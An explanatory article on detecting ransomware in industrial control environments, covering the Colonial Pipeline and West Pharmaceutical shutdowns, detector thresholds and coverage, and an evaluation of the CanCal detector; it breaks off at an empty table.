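# AI-based ransomware detection in operational technology: deployment, thresholds and automated response

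## Operational technology, ransomware and learned detectors

Operational technology (OT) consists of computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the controllers that open valves in a waterworks, the screens from which staff run a power station, and the servers that record what a factory made. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as email, orders and payroll. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can read them without a key, which the attackers offer to sell. Many attackers also copy the files first and threaten to publish them.

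Ransomware usually stops a factory or pipeline without touching the controllers. It encrypts ordinary computers that staff need to run the plant, or alarms the owners enough that they shut the plant down themselves. Security companies sell detectors that learn from data what an attack or normal operation looks like, and some of these products can cut off an account or a computer without human approval. A mistaken cutoff in an office locks someone out of their email for an hour, but in a plant it can stop production, which is the harm the detector is meant to prevent. How far to trust a detector to act without approval depends on what it can monitor and how often it is wrong.

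### One plant, level by level

An imaginary dairy pasteurises and bottles milk. Engineers would usually describe its computers with the Purdue model, which sorts machines into levels by how close they are to the physical process. The model is decades old, but *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) still uses it. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote that document, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

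Level 0 is the temperature probes, pumps and steam valve. Level 1 is the controllers. One of them, a programmable logic controller (PLC), reads a probe many times a second and adjusts the steam valve to hold the milk at 72 °C. Level 2 is the operator screens, or human-machine interfaces (HMIs), and the supervisory software behind them, often called SCADA. Staff use these to watch the temperature and change its target. Level 3 is the site's servers, including the historian, a database of past readings, and the system that schedules what each line bottles next. Levels 4 and 5 are the office and company networks, which handle orders, invoices and email.

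The dairy's steam boiler also has a safety instrumented system, an independent device that shuts off the burner when pressure passes a limit, regardless of what the other computers are doing.

If everything from Level 2 upward stopped working, the PLC would still keep the milk at 72 °C. But nobody in the control room could see the temperature (loss of view) or change it (loss of control), so a sensible operator would stop the line. The machines at Levels 2 and 3 are mostly ordinary Windows computers and servers. Many are virtual, with a dozen running on a single physical machine under software called a hypervisor. Ransomware written for offices can run on all of these systems.

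Offices tend to put confidentiality first when they think about security. A thief who copies the dairy's temperature log has done it very little harm, whereas a control room that loses its screens for an afternoon may have to throw the milk away. So availability comes first, alongside safety, a word that CISA's guidance reserves for physical safety because these systems run things like dams and wastewater treatment that can injure people. (Confidentiality still counts for something. Technical drawings are worth stealing, and ransomware groups steal them.)

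The equipment is also old, because plants replace a controller when the machinery around it wears out, which can take decades. Installing a patch may mean stopping the process, and the maker may refuse to support a system that the owner has altered. Many controllers have no room for security software. Sometimes there is no patch to install. Dragos, a US company that sells security monitoring for industrial networks, found no patch or mitigation in 25% of the vulnerability advisories it reviewed for 2025, according to *Launched*, the post that introduced its 2026 annual report. Patching may be less urgent than this figure suggests, since Dragos judged that only 3% of vulnerabilities needed immediate action and that 71% could wait for the next maintenance stop or for some other safeguard.

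Controllers often react badly to security tools built for offices, but a Windows server at Level 3 can frequently run the same protection as an office machine if its maker allows it. The claim in a Dragos white paper that IT security tools "cannot safely operate in OT networks" is therefore too broad, and it serves to promote the company's own products.

### How an attack stops production

Textbook accounts of ransomware describe what the malicious program does. In *Ransomware and Artificial Intelligence*, a review of earlier reviews, Daengsi, Pornpongtechavanich and colleagues (2026) list six stages: reconnaissance, delivery of the program, execution, persistence (arranging to survive a restart), encryption and extortion. For the industrial attacks of 2026, it is more useful to track the intruder, who logs in, spends days looking around with the victim's own tools, and brings in the encrypting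 program near the end.

Attackers often log in with valid credentials. Dragos found stolen credentials for a remote-access connection (a VPN), or for the gateway machine that leads into the plant, in 73% of all the incidents it has ever responded to. Dragos' *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q2 2026* describes an intrusion by the Akira group that began with an old VPN account that did not require a second login factor.

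From there the intruder spreads, collecting passwords and moving between machines. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, advises defenders to watch for odd use of standard administration tools such as remote desktop and PowerShell, because intruders use them too. But when Dragos's testers attacked clients' networks with such tools, 56% of the tests succeeded without triggering an alert. Dragos also found poor separation between office and plant networks in 81% of its assessments.

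Next, before encrypting anything, the intruder copies data out, in Akira's case through legitimate file-sharing services, and destroys the backups so that the victim cannot simply restore everything. Groups now routinely disable endpoint detection and response (EDR) software before encryption too, because it monitors activity on each computer and can block it. One common method is to install a genuine but flawed driver and use the flaw to switch the protection off.

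Ransomware attacks don't always end in encryption. The security vendor Sophos (2025) reports that half of manufacturers stopped attacks before encryption, and Dragos describes a continuing shift toward groups that steal data without encrypting anything. Such theft can be very expensive, but it doesn't stop production.

The time available to detect an intrusion varies widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Significant Rise in Ransomware Attacks Targeting Industrial Operations* cites the annual report's average dwell time of 42 days for ransomware in OT environments. Dwell time is the period an intruder spends inside before being noticed or striking. The Akira intruder needed several days, and Dragos's Q2 analysis describes a data-theft group that went from first contact to stolen files within one business day. The 42-day average is therefore a poor guide to how fast a detector has to be.

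Production can then stop in three ways. The first is through the site's own servers, as in a case from Dragos's 2026 annual report. An attacker used compromised VPN access to reach a hypervisor next to the plant network and released ransomware on the virtual machines that supported the SCADA system. The attacker touched no device that directly controlled equipment, but without those machines operators could not monitor or control the process, and operations were delayed until staff had rebuilt the systems. In the dairy, encrypting one machine in a server cupboard would disrupt production as much as sabotaging many valves.

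Production can also stop when a plant loses the business systems it depends on. A dairy that cannot read its orders, print its labels or record which batch went where may have to stop bottling even though every machine at Levels 0 to 3 is unaffected. The third way is a precautionary shutdown, where the owners stop operations because the attack might reach them, as Colonial Pipeline did in 2021 and West Pharmaceutical Services did in May 2026.

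From outside, it can be hard to tell whether an attack stopped a plant directly or the owners shut it down as a precaution. When Mackay Sugar halted two Australian mills in June 2026, Dragos said with only low confidence that the attack had mainly hit office systems, and left open which of the two had stopped the milling. The difference matters because better detection can prevent the encryption of a hypervisor, but it prevents a precautionary shutdown only if it gives the owners good grounds for believing that the plant is clean.

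Operators who lose their screens can run a plant by hand, but rarely for long. In a November 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 15% of respondents said they could run their plants manually for more than 48 hours (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*).

### How common it is

The usual figures for ransomware attacks on industrial organisations come from Dragos, which counts victims largely from the leak sites where ransomware groups name the organisations they say they have attacked. It counted about 3,300 industrial victims in 2025, up from 1,693 in 2024. Its quarterly figures for 2025 add up to 3,318, so the annual and quarterly series appear to use the same method.

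| Quarter | Industrial ransomware incidents, Dragos |
|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 708 |
| Q2 2025 | 657 |
| Q3 2025 | 742 |
| Q4 2025 | 1,211 |
| Q1 2026 | 1,020 |
| Q2 2026 | 1,140 |
| Q3 2026 | about 1,265 (calculated) |

The last row is calculated from published figures. Mooney (2026), in *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q3 2026*, reports a rise of 11% on the previous quarter, which gives about 1,265. FoodProcessing's *Manufacturing accounts for 69% of industrial ransomware incidents* reports 876 manufacturing victims in the same quarter, 69% of the total, which gives about 1,270.

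These are claims by criminals, who have reasons to exaggerate. They also post victims in batches. In Q2 2026, a new group called Deadlock listed 33 industrial victims in a single week, which Dragos interprets as a bulk disclosure of attacks carried out over a longer period. Dragos attributes the jump at the end of 2025 partly to data-theft campaigns, so it doesn't necessarily mean that many more plants stopped. However, Dragos argues that the true number is far higher, because companies record an attack as an "IT incident" when the encrypted machine was a Windows server, even if that server ran the plant's supervisory software. This seems broadly right, though Dragos sells OT security and has an interest in saying so.

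A SANS survey is a useful check because it does not rely on leak sites. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the largest single-year jump in incidents that SANS has recorded, and Zorz puts the increase at 1.7 times. Dragos's count for Q3 2026 is also about 1.7 times its count for Q3 2025. The close match is probably a coincidence, since the survey covers OT incidents and not ransomware alone, but both sources point to steep growth.

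Manufacturers accounted for 747 of the 1,140 incidents in Q2 2026, electric utilities for 8 and water utilities for 4. Dragos observed no case that quarter in which a ransomware operator directly manipulated a control system. Where operations stopped, the cause was encryption or precautionary shutdown of the systems on which OT depends. Many plants record little, so Dragos may have missed some cases of direct manipulation. Its observation does fit attackers' incentives, because an attacker who can stop a dairy by encrypting one hypervisor has no reason to learn how pasteurisers work. The groups that do study how plants work are mostly state-aligned, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*.

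### Where a learned detector can watch

A learned detector is software that detects malicious or abnormal activity using a model fitted to data, whereas older tools use handwritten rules. In a plant, it can monitor activity on computers, network traffic between them, and the physical process.

Ransomware leaves fairly clear signs on the computer itself when it encrypts files. A process opens thousands of files in a few minutes and rewrites each one as data with no pattern, which software can measure. EDR products run on the computer and look for these signs, but they have to be on the right machine and still running. Controllers can't host them, and intruders switch them off. In at least one case, Akira got into a victim's hypervisor, created a new virtual machine and launched the ransomware from it. That machine had none of the victim's protection because the attacker had just built it.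 Another operation, WantToCry, encrypted files on exposed file servers over the network, with no malicious program on the victim's machine for a detector to find.

Network monitoring avoids part of this problem. A device reads a copy of the traffic from a switch, so nobody has to install anything on an old controller. Plant traffic also suits this method because it is repetitive, with the same screen requesting the same readings from the same controller day and night. If an office laptop starts sending commands to the steam valve's controller, that stands out. Traffic is far more varied in the office network, where most of these attacks begin, and attackers can hide in it. In Q2 2026, for example, an affiliate of the group DragonForce routed its commands through Microsoft Teams relay servers.

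Physical measurements provide a check that doesn't rely on what the computers report about their own state. When the steam valve opens, the milk should warm up within seconds, and a model that has learned this relation can detect when it fails. That could expose an intruder who moves valves or feeds false readings to the screens, but it is of little use against ordinary ransomware. In the hypervisor case, the physical equipment still worked, so a model of temperatures and flows would have detected nothing wrong except, perhaps, that its data had stopped arriving.

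All of this depends on someone collecting the data, but Dragos estimates that fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have monitoring in place. In the 2025 SANS survey, which asked a narrower question, 10% of respondents reported full visibility at Level 2, according to Dragos's summary. Dragos also says that 30% of its 2025 response cases began with staff noticing strange behaviour in the plant, without any alert. In a press release, Dragos claims that organisations with good OT visibility contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. Monitoring probably helps, but companies that pay for it are also likely to have better backups and more security staff, and the comparison can't separate those effects.

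### Known attacks, baselines and thresholds

One of the two main ways to train a detector is to give a classifier labelled examples of attacks and harmless activity. The classifier then estimates which group a new observation belongs to. The examples can describe a program's code before it runs or its behaviour while running, and Daengsi and colleagues conclude that models combining the two are effective. A classifier tends to do well on attacks that resemble its examples but may fail to detect those that don't.

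The alternative is a detector that learns without examples of attacks. It builds a baseline, a model of normal behaviour, and scores how far each new observation departs from it. Suppose the dairy's engineering workstation contacts 3 controllers on an average day, with a standard deviation of 1. A simple score is the distance from the average divided by the standard deviation, so a day with 6 controllers scores (6 − 3) / 1 = 3. This method can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it also reacts to a new product line because the baseline describes the plant before the change. CISA's guidance lists this drift among the risks of AI in OT.

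The dwell times also show how an intruder can contaminate a baseline. If an intruder has already been active in a network for a week when a detector begins its 30 days of learning what is normal, the detector may learn to treat the intruder's activity as normal.

Either kind of detector produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the detector flags activity as a possible attack. A false positive is harmless activity that scores above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless observations that do. A missed attack is one that scores below it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but flags more harmless activity, and raising it does the reverse.

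Some cases defeat any threshold. Say an intruder on the workstation contacts 6 controllers, for a score of 3, while a technician doing the yearly maintenance contacts 8, for a score of 5. A threshold of 2 flags both of them. A threshold of 4 flags the technician and misses the intruder, and at 6 the detector is silent about both. What would help is different information, such as the maintenance calendar. (Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, depends on something else again, namely how rare attacks are.)

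A system that can respond by itself needs two thresholds: an alert threshold, above which it notifies a person, and an action threshold, above which it acts without human approval. The action is typically containment, such as disabling an account, isolating a computer or closing off part of the network. False alerts take up people's attention, and CISA warns in its guidance that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further human error, unnecessary downtime or safety incidents. Spurious containment, when the system acts but there is no attack, can do much more harm, depending on which machine is affected.

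That is difficult in practice because companies often don't know what each machine does. Help Net Security describes cases where people treated engineering workstations and operator screens as standard Windows computers. An automated system using an inventory with that mistake would isolate the dairy's operator screen as readily as a laptop in the sales office, and the operator would have the same loss of view that ransomware causes.

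## Colonial Pipeline and West Pharmaceutical: shutdowns ordered as a precaution

People also shut down equipment that no attacker has reached. Colonial Pipeline is the best-documented case because Congress questioned its chief executive about it. Its pipeline runs more than 5,500 miles from the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor and carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021, staff stopped the whole line after finding a ransom note on an office computer. When the chief executive testified a month later, investigators had still found no evidence that the attackers had entered the systems that run the pipeline.

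### Colonial's five and a half days

Colonial hired the security firm Mandiant on the morning it found the note, and Mandiant traced the intrusion to 29 April, eight days earlier. In his *Prepared Statement* (2021), Charles Carmakal of Mandiant told a House committee that someone had logged in with an employee's username and password, through an old VPN profile that did not require a one-time passcode. Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the company could not see the profile and that hired testers had not found it either (hearing record, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). The committee's chairman, Gary Peters, said that the attackers had copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours.

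According to *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021), an employee found the ransom note on a machine in the office network just before 5:00 a.m. on Friday 7 May and notified the control room supervisor, who ordered a shutdown. The supervisor didn't need approval from above, because anyone at Colonial may stop work if they believe the safety of its systems is at risk. Staff began closing the line at about 5:55, and by 6:10 they had confirmed that all of it was down. A detector could have changed the decision only in the hour before the closing began.

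During that hour, staff knew that ransomware had encrypted office systems, but not where the attackers had got in or how far they had gone. The shutdown order was meant to keep the malware from spreading to the OT network, "if it had not already", as Blount put it. He told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the company probably did not know for days whether the attackers could have changed pressures or flows. Staff also could not rule out a physical attack, so they drove more than 29,000 miles along the pipeline looking for damage.

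Colonial began returning its lines to service on the evening of Wednesday 12 May, about five and a half days after it stopped them. The whole system had been down only once before, for a couple of hours at the turn of the year 2000. Staff kept the fuel under pressure so that they could restart sooner, and they read gauges in the field because the OT was, as Blount put it, "not visible". This loss of view affected a network that the attackers had apparently never touched, so Colonial had presumably taken the systems offline itself.

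Nearly 16,000 filling stations ran out of fuel. Drivers fought in queues and filled garbage bags with petrol. On 8 May Colonial paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, before it knew how much of its network the attack had affected. The Justice Department later recovered 63.7 of the bitcoin. The attackers' decryption tool only partly worked, and a month later Colonial was still restoring seven finance systems.

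Colonial stopped the pipeline at 6:10 on Friday as a precaution, but the encryption of its IT systems probably explains a good part of why the pipeline was still down on Tuesday. Blount told the Senate committee that the first week's work was to restore the IT systems Colonial needed to run the pipeline safely. The operations team considered running the whole line by hand but decided that repairing those systems would be quicker. A detector that showed the OT to be clean might have delayed or shortened the shutdown, but it would not have restored the IT systems.

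### West Pharmaceutical Services and Mackay Sugar

West Pharmaceutical Services, which makes packaging and delivery systems for injectable drugs, detected an intrusion on 4 May 2026 and responded by "proactively taking systems offline globally" to contain it, according to its amended filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (West Pharmaceutical Services, 2026). Three days later it concluded that the attack was material, meaning important enough that investors needed to know. The attackers had copied data and encrypted some systems.

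Shipping, receiving and manufacturing were disrupted at sites in several countries. By 15 May, West's largest plant, at Eschweiler in Germany, was fully running again and many other sites had resumed shipments, according to Reuters' *West Pharma says operations recovering after cyberattack* (2026). By then, West's shares had fallen about 7% since the incident. On 20 May, sixteen days after detecting the intrusion, the company announced that it had restored operations across its sites and expected no material effect on its 2026 outlook (Pandey, 2026).

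Dragos calls West Pharmaceutical Services the quarter's clearest case of a manufacturer shutting down its whole enterprise to contain an IT intrusion. That seems right, although West's *Company Impact Updates* (2026) attributes the disruption to both "the incident and the Company's proactive response". The attackers encrypted some systems, so some sites might have stopped even if West had not shut anything down.

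West detected the intrusion before it shut down its systems globally, so detection does not necessarily prevent shutdowns. If an alert shows an intruder in one place and there is no evidence about anywhere else, managers have a reason to switch everything off.

The two companies' precautionary shutdowns affected other people very differently. West expected to make up the loss within the year. Colonial's customers began running out of fuel within days, and Blount testified that his main worry on the first day was fuel for ambulances and other emergency services. A shutdown policy that is sensible for a packaging company could therefore be a bad one for a pipeline.

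A plant that has stopped can quickly come under pressure to restart, as Mackay Sugar did in June 2026. The company disclosed an attack on 10 June, days into the crushing season, after halting milling and cane haulage at its Farleigh and Racecourse mills. It is unclear whether the halt was a precaution. By 12 June the company had resumed limited manual crushing at one mill to use cane that growers had cut before the attack.

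### Running by hand

When LockerGoga ransomware struck the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in March 2019, the company isolated its plants from the network and ran some of them by hand instead of shutting everything down. Its smelters kept producing with extra manual work. The division that presses aluminium into profiles for buildings and cars was disrupted much more, and some of its plants stopped. Hydro did not pay the ransom.

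Isolating a plant limits the spread of an attack without stopping all production, provided the plant can run on its own. Colonial apparently could not isolate its pipelines without shutting them down. Senator Rob Portman told the hearing that the company had disconnected its operational systems to keep the attackers out and that this had made the pipelines unusable. John Strand, whose firm Colonial hired after the attack, says more generally that some old industrial equipment cannot be cut off from the rest of the network without serious operational problems.

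Strand was commenting on a report by an industry group, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, which cites the SANS finding on manual operation. The report's wording is stricter than the usual summary. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, describes the 15% as respondents who said their organisations could *fully* sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. A plant that could keep half its lines going for a month would presumably answer no, so the figure doesn't mean that the other 85% would be at a standstill on the third day. However, respondents were estimating what their own plants could do, and many may never have tried running them manually.

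Forty-eight hours is short compared with the outages above. Colonial was down for about five and a half days, and West took sixteen days to restore all its sites. Foxconn, an electronics manufacturer, had roughly two weeks of disrupted production at its North American plants in May 2026, according to Dragos.

Colonial ran some local lines by hand within hours. Blount told the Senate committee that this was possible because a few employees still remembered how the company had worked before its present computers, and that this generation was retiring. *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*, a commentary by the law firm Vinson & Elkins, reports that the federal pipeline regulator later alleged Colonial had not tested a communication plan for manual operation at six locations between Louisiana and New Jersey. The allegation concerned Colonial's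 preparation for manual operation, not whether it should have shut down.

Staff also have to do more than move the product. In *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery*, a review of how factories recover from ransomware, Chiu (2026) points out that manual production still has to be safe, leave an auditable record and yield valid output. The dairy's staff could hold milk at 72 °C with a thermometer and a hand valve, but they would still need proof of which batches had reached that temperature.

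### What the absence of an alert proves

Operators order precautionary shutdowns because they don't know where the intruder is. If a detector had been watching Colonial's OT network since before 29 April and had raised no alert, the supervisor might have had grounds to cut the link to the office network and keep pumping. On this argument, the main benefit of a detector is to show which parts of a plant the intruder hasn't reached, so that owners stop only the parts in danger.

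The strength of that evidence depends on how much of the plant the detector covers. Suppose 1,000 plants each find a ransom note on an office computer, and in 200 of them the intruder has also touched the OT network. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of intrusions on machines that run it, that an intruder is as likely to touch a covered machine as an uncovered one, and that the detector never raises a false alarm. The numbers are illustrative, and the last assumption is generous.

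With half the machines covered, the detector can detect 100 of the 200 intrusions, and it catches 90 of them. The other 110 plants with an intruder get no alert, and neither do the 800 clean plants. So even when the detector works as specified, the absence of an alert lowers the chance that the intruder has touched the OT only from 20% to about 12% (110/910).

In general, if *p* is the chance before looking at the detector, *c* the share of machines covered and *d* the share of intrusions caught where the detector is present, then

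P(OT touched, given no alert) = *p*(1 − *cd*) / (1 − *pcd*).

| Machines covered | Intrusions missed, out of 200 | Chance that OT is touched, given no alert |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 182 | 18.5% |
| 50% | 110 | 12.1% |
| 95% | 29 | 3.5% |
| 100% | 20 | 2.4% |

At 95% coverage the absence of an alert is strong evidence, but few plants are close to that. The SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap Between Fast Detection and Slow Recovery* (2025) summarizes a survey of more than 330 industrial security professionals, of whom only 12.6% reported full visibility across the stages of an industrial attack. The largest gaps were near the controllers, where an operator deciding whether to shut down would most need visibility. Coverage figures also count only the machines a company knows about, so they would have missed Colonial's old VPN profile, which its staff could not see.

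The 90% may also be too high. If a detector missed 56% of intrusions, as clients' defences did in Dragos's tests, the absence of an alert would lower the chance to about 12% even if it covered every machine, no better than in the first example. A sensor that an intruder has switched off provides no evidence that its part of the plant is clean, but on a badly designed display it can look the same as a working sensor that has detected nothing.

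The calculation may understate the detector's value because it treats an intrusion as a single chance of detection, whereas an intruder in a plant usually moves between machines. If the intruder touches three machines and each gives an independent chance of detection, half coverage misses only about 17% of intrusions and the operator's doubt falls to 4%. In practice the chances are rarely independent, because coverage tends to stop at the edge of a site or network segment, and an intruder who stays in the uncovered part can touch thirty machines without raising an alert.

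Records of eight quiet days before the ransom note are much more useful than a scan started at 5:00 that morning. Those eight days were also Colonial's best chance to avoid the whole episode. An alert about a login through a disused profile, or about 100 gigabytes leaving the network, might have let staff remove the intruder before the ransom note appeared.

### Stopping when the plant is clean

Blount defended the shutdown even though the OT appeared to be clean. He told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that if there was a 1% chance that the attackers had compromised the OT, "it was worth shutting the pipeline system down". By that standard, none of the rows in the table would have justified keeping the pipeline running. To lower the estimated chance of compromise from 20% to 1%, a detector would have to catch about 96% of all intrusions into the OT, including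 those on machines it doesn't cover.

Taken literally, Blount's 1% standard is too strict. It implies that running a compromised pipeline is about a hundred times as bad as stopping a clean one. That may be true of a rupture near a town, but a long fuel shortage can also kill people. Few companies that find ransomware on their office networks could say on the first morning that the chance of compromised control systems is below 1%, so nearly all of them would have to shut down. Blount was defending a decision he had already made, and the figure is probably better read as emphasis.

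The argument would still hold with a higher number, though. The supervisor had to decide based on what Colonial knew at 5:00, and a shutdown can be right on the evidence and still turn out to have been unnecessary. An operator who shuts down at a 12% chance of infection will find the plant clean about seven times in eight, even if shutting down is the correct policy every time.

A shutdown also guards against what the intruder might do next. The detector can at best indicate that the OT is clean now, not that it will still be clean in an hour if attackers remain active in the connected office network. Closing a line in fifteen minutes under full control is also safer than losing the screens halfway through a delivery. The risk of a later attack is a weaker reason to stop if the company can reliably cut the connection and run the plant without it, as Hydro did at its smelters. A company that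 has practised this has less need of a very good detector.

Knowledge about the attacker can matter as much as coverage. Blount testified that DarkSide, the group behind the attack, did not typically get into OT. If knowing this had lowered the starting chance from 20% to 5%, the absence of an alert at 95% coverage would have lowered it further to about 0.8%, which meets even Blount's standard. But Colonial had to decide within an hour, and it first spoke to the FBI's DarkSide specialists later that day.

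A detector's records may be more useful after the plant has stopped, because operators have more time to decide on a restart than on a shutdown. Blount described staff searching all of Colonial's systems for malware before they judged it safe to resume. Chiu lists nine ways factory recoveries fail, including unsafe reconnection of OT and a lack of proof that it is safe to resume. He argues that a restart should rest on evidence others can check about where the restored copies came from, which accounts are trustworthy, and whether the controllers' settings are correct. In the SANS Institute survey, respondents detected nearly half of incidents within 24 hours, but 19% of incidents took more than a month to remedy fully. Good detector records from the weeks before an attack could considerably shorten the search for malware, even at a plant where nobody would have trusted the detector enough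 to keep the plant running.

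## CanCal: detecting encryption on the computer where it starts

An intruder who has gone unnoticed for days still has to encrypt the files, which gives defenders one last chance to stop the attack. CanCal runs on Windows computers, detects programs that behave like ransomware, and stops them within about three seconds, without waiting for human approval. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) presented *CanCal* at CCS, a leading academic conference on computer security. By then, a commercial product containing the detector had been running on 3.32 million computers for over a year.

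The CanCal paper uses "industrial environments" in its full title to mean large-scale commercial use, not control systems. It measures the computing resources CanCal uses on a standard office computer. CanCal is still relevant to plants because their operator screens and site servers are also mostly Windows machines.

### What encryption looks like on a computer

Ransomware has to read each file, write an encrypted version, and overwrite or delete the original. A word processor does much the same when somebody saves a document, so the scale of the activity is a more useful sign of ransomware than the individual steps. If one process rewrites or renames files of a dozen types in many folders within a few seconds, there are few harmless explanations, mainly backup and compression software.

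Another signal is rising randomness, which engineers measure as entropy. If each byte value *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of a file, the file's entropy in bits per byte is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

A byte can take 256 values, so the maximum entropy is log₂ 256 = 8 bits per byte. Suppose the dairy's temperature log uses only 16 different characters, all equally often. Every *p*ᵢ is then 1/16, and the entropy is log₂ 16 = 4. After encryption, all 256 values are about equally common, and the entropy is close to 8. A detector can flag a process that keeps replacing low-entropy files with high-entropy ones.

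Compressed files also look random, which makes encryption harder to detect. A modern Word document is a zip archive, and photographs and videos are already compressed. Ineza, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware*, encrypted growing portions of 26,482 files and measured the change in entropy. Encrypting each additional tenth of an old-format Excel file raised its entropy by about 0.35 bits. For MP4 videos the rise was 0.0036 bits, roughly a hundredth as much, so a threshold tuned on spreadsheets would be useless for video.

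Attackers exploit this by encrypting only part of each file, which makes the file unusable but changes its statistics less. Ineza and colleagues list Akira, Play and LockBit among the groups that do so. The researchers got better results from neural networks that examine a file in small chunks than from networks that process it whole, since a chunk is more likely to be either fully encrypted or untouched.

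Decoy files can reveal ransomware without statistics. A decoy looks like an ordinary document, but nobody has any reason to change it, so a process that does is suspect. Deleting shadow copies, the earlier versions of files that Windows can keep, is also suspicious. Daengsi and colleagues place this deletion in the stage before encryption, so a detector that catches it could act before the first file is lost. However, an administrator short of disk space may delete the same copies.

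These signals can also expose a wiper, malware that destroys data without offering to restore it. EDR software blocked one at a Polish plant in December 2025.

### How CanCal picks out a process

Recording everything that every process does to every file takes a lot of computing resources. Decoys take little, but on their own they raise too many false alarms. Wang and colleagues cite a trial of an earlier decoy system, RTrap, that produced one false alarm for every 510 user files over four weeks. At that rate, a company with 1,000 computers and 100,000 files on each would get about 196,000 false alarms every four weeks. CanCal therefore uses lightweight triggers to select suspicious processes and runs its learned model only on those.

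The decoys are one of CanCal's triggers. CanCal puts them in folders that ransomware tends to reach early, because ransomware that reaches the decoys last has already encrypted everything else. The decoys have plausible names, and the documents among them contain plausible text.

The other trigger is the ransom note. CanCal splits the text of new or modified files into runs of three consecutive words, such as "all your files", and adds up scores for the runs that are common in known notes. At the chosen threshold, this caught over 87% of notes with no false alarms. The sample was small, though. The related test used to choose three-word runs had 158 notes and 100 harmless files, and zero false alarms in 100 files is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

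Neither trigger counts as proof. When a process sets one off, CanCal starts recording its file operations in one-second windows and works out 12 features that an emergency response team of six people helped to choose. They include:

- how many files the process created, deleted and renamed
- how the number of file types changed, and how many types it deleted for each one it created
- how many files with the same name it created, and in how many folders

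The last item is another way to detect ransom notes, because ransomware writes the same note in many folders, whereas ordinary software usually writes a file with a given default name in one place. CanCal combines these features with a neural network's compressed summary of the process's operations. Gradient-boosted decision trees then make the final decision by adding up the outputs of many small trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the ones before it. The model takes up 29.3 kilobytes and produces a decision in 30 milliseconds.

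While the threat level is low, CanCal keeps tracking the process. When the level is high, CanCal terminates the process and can also disconnect the computer from the network.

The filtering reduces the load on the processor. On an office computer with two processor cores and 4 GB of memory, monitoring every process used 6.7% of the processor on average and 26.6% at its peak. With the triggers in place, these figures fell to 0.6% and 6.2%. This reduction could determine whether the software is tolerable on an old operator screen.

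### Detection and false alarms

Wang and colleagues ran their samples in virtual machines that they could reset after each attack. They trained the model on 1,335 ransomware samples from 2018 to 2022 and tested it on another 426 that no antivirus engine on the scanning site VirusTotal recognised. CanCal correctly classified 99.65% of the 555,678 events that these unknown samples produced. One attack produces many events, so CanCal could have missed the other 1,938 and still stopped every attack. In a separate test, it stopped 248 of 250 attacks from the first half of 2023.

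CanCal did especially well against process injection, where ransomware runs inside a legitimate program's process. It stopped all 57 such attacks, while the four commercial rivals stopped 53, 36, 13 and 9. The comparison used the February 2023 version of every product, which seems fair, but two of the researchers work for the security company Sangfor, and the paper does not name the rivals.

CanCal reports 7 false alarms in 1,885,490 harmless events, about 4 in a million, but the rate in a plant could be higher. The paper leaves out zip, encryption and backup programs because they behave like ransomware. These programs are the most likely source of false alarms, and a plant's servers may well run one every night. The paper also counts the seven errors over its whole collection of harmless events and lists no separate test set for them, so the model had probably trained on much of that data.

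An appendix suggests a higher rate. To choose between types of model, the authors held back 17,569 samples, and the winning type reached 99.38% accuracy, 98.66% precision and 96.84% recall (the share of attacks caught). Together, these numbers imply about 32 false alarms among some 15,000 harmless samples, or 0.2%. That is more than 500 times the headline rate. The appendix test used default settings and less data, so the finished detector may well do better, but the gap is too large to ignore. (A comparison table in the paper gives CanCal's false positive rate as 0.17%. This may be a copying error, since 0.17% is also the share of ransomware events that it missed in training.)

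Over nine months of continuous testing, the behaviour model cut the number of alerts needing human review from 3,192 to 750. CanCal gives these as figures per computer, but 750 would mean nearly three alerts a day on every machine, so they are more likely totals for a test group.

From March 2023 to April 2024, the deployed product stopped 61 attacks. The victims examined in detail included chemical companies, equipment manufacturers and a coal mine. This is better evidence than any sandbox test, because real attackers chose the targets and methods, but it is narrow. Two ransomware families, Tellyouthepass and Mallox, account for 55 of the 61 attacks. All five attacks that used a previously unknown vulnerability came from Tellyouthepass on a single day, 15 May 2023, and were probably one campaign. The paper gives no count of attacks that CanCal missed in the field, so nobody can calculate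 a detection rate from the deployment.

### How many files a delay costs

The damage before a detector acts is roughly

files lost = encryption speed × delay.

Davis, in *Gone in 52 Seconds…and 42 Minutes*, measured how fast ransomware encrypts files in 2022 for the software company Splunk. He ran ten samples from each of ten ransomware families on four Windows set-ups, each with 98,561 files. LockBit's median time to encrypt them was 5 minutes 50 seconds, or about 282 files a second. Its fastest sample finished in 4 minutes 9 seconds. The average of the ten family medians was much longer, at 42 minutes 52 seconds.

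A year later, *Rorschach* (Vinopal, Yarizadeh and Gekker, 2023) described a new strain that the security company Check Point had found in an attack on a US firm. In Check Point's tests, Rorschach encrypted 220,000 files in 4 minutes 30 seconds, compared with 7 minutes for LockBit 3.0 (Paganini, 2023, *Rorschach ransomware has the fastest file-encrypting routine to date*). The two companies used different computers and files, so only results from the same source are comparable.

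| Ransomware | Files per second | Lost in 0.1 s | Lost in 3 s | Lost in 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
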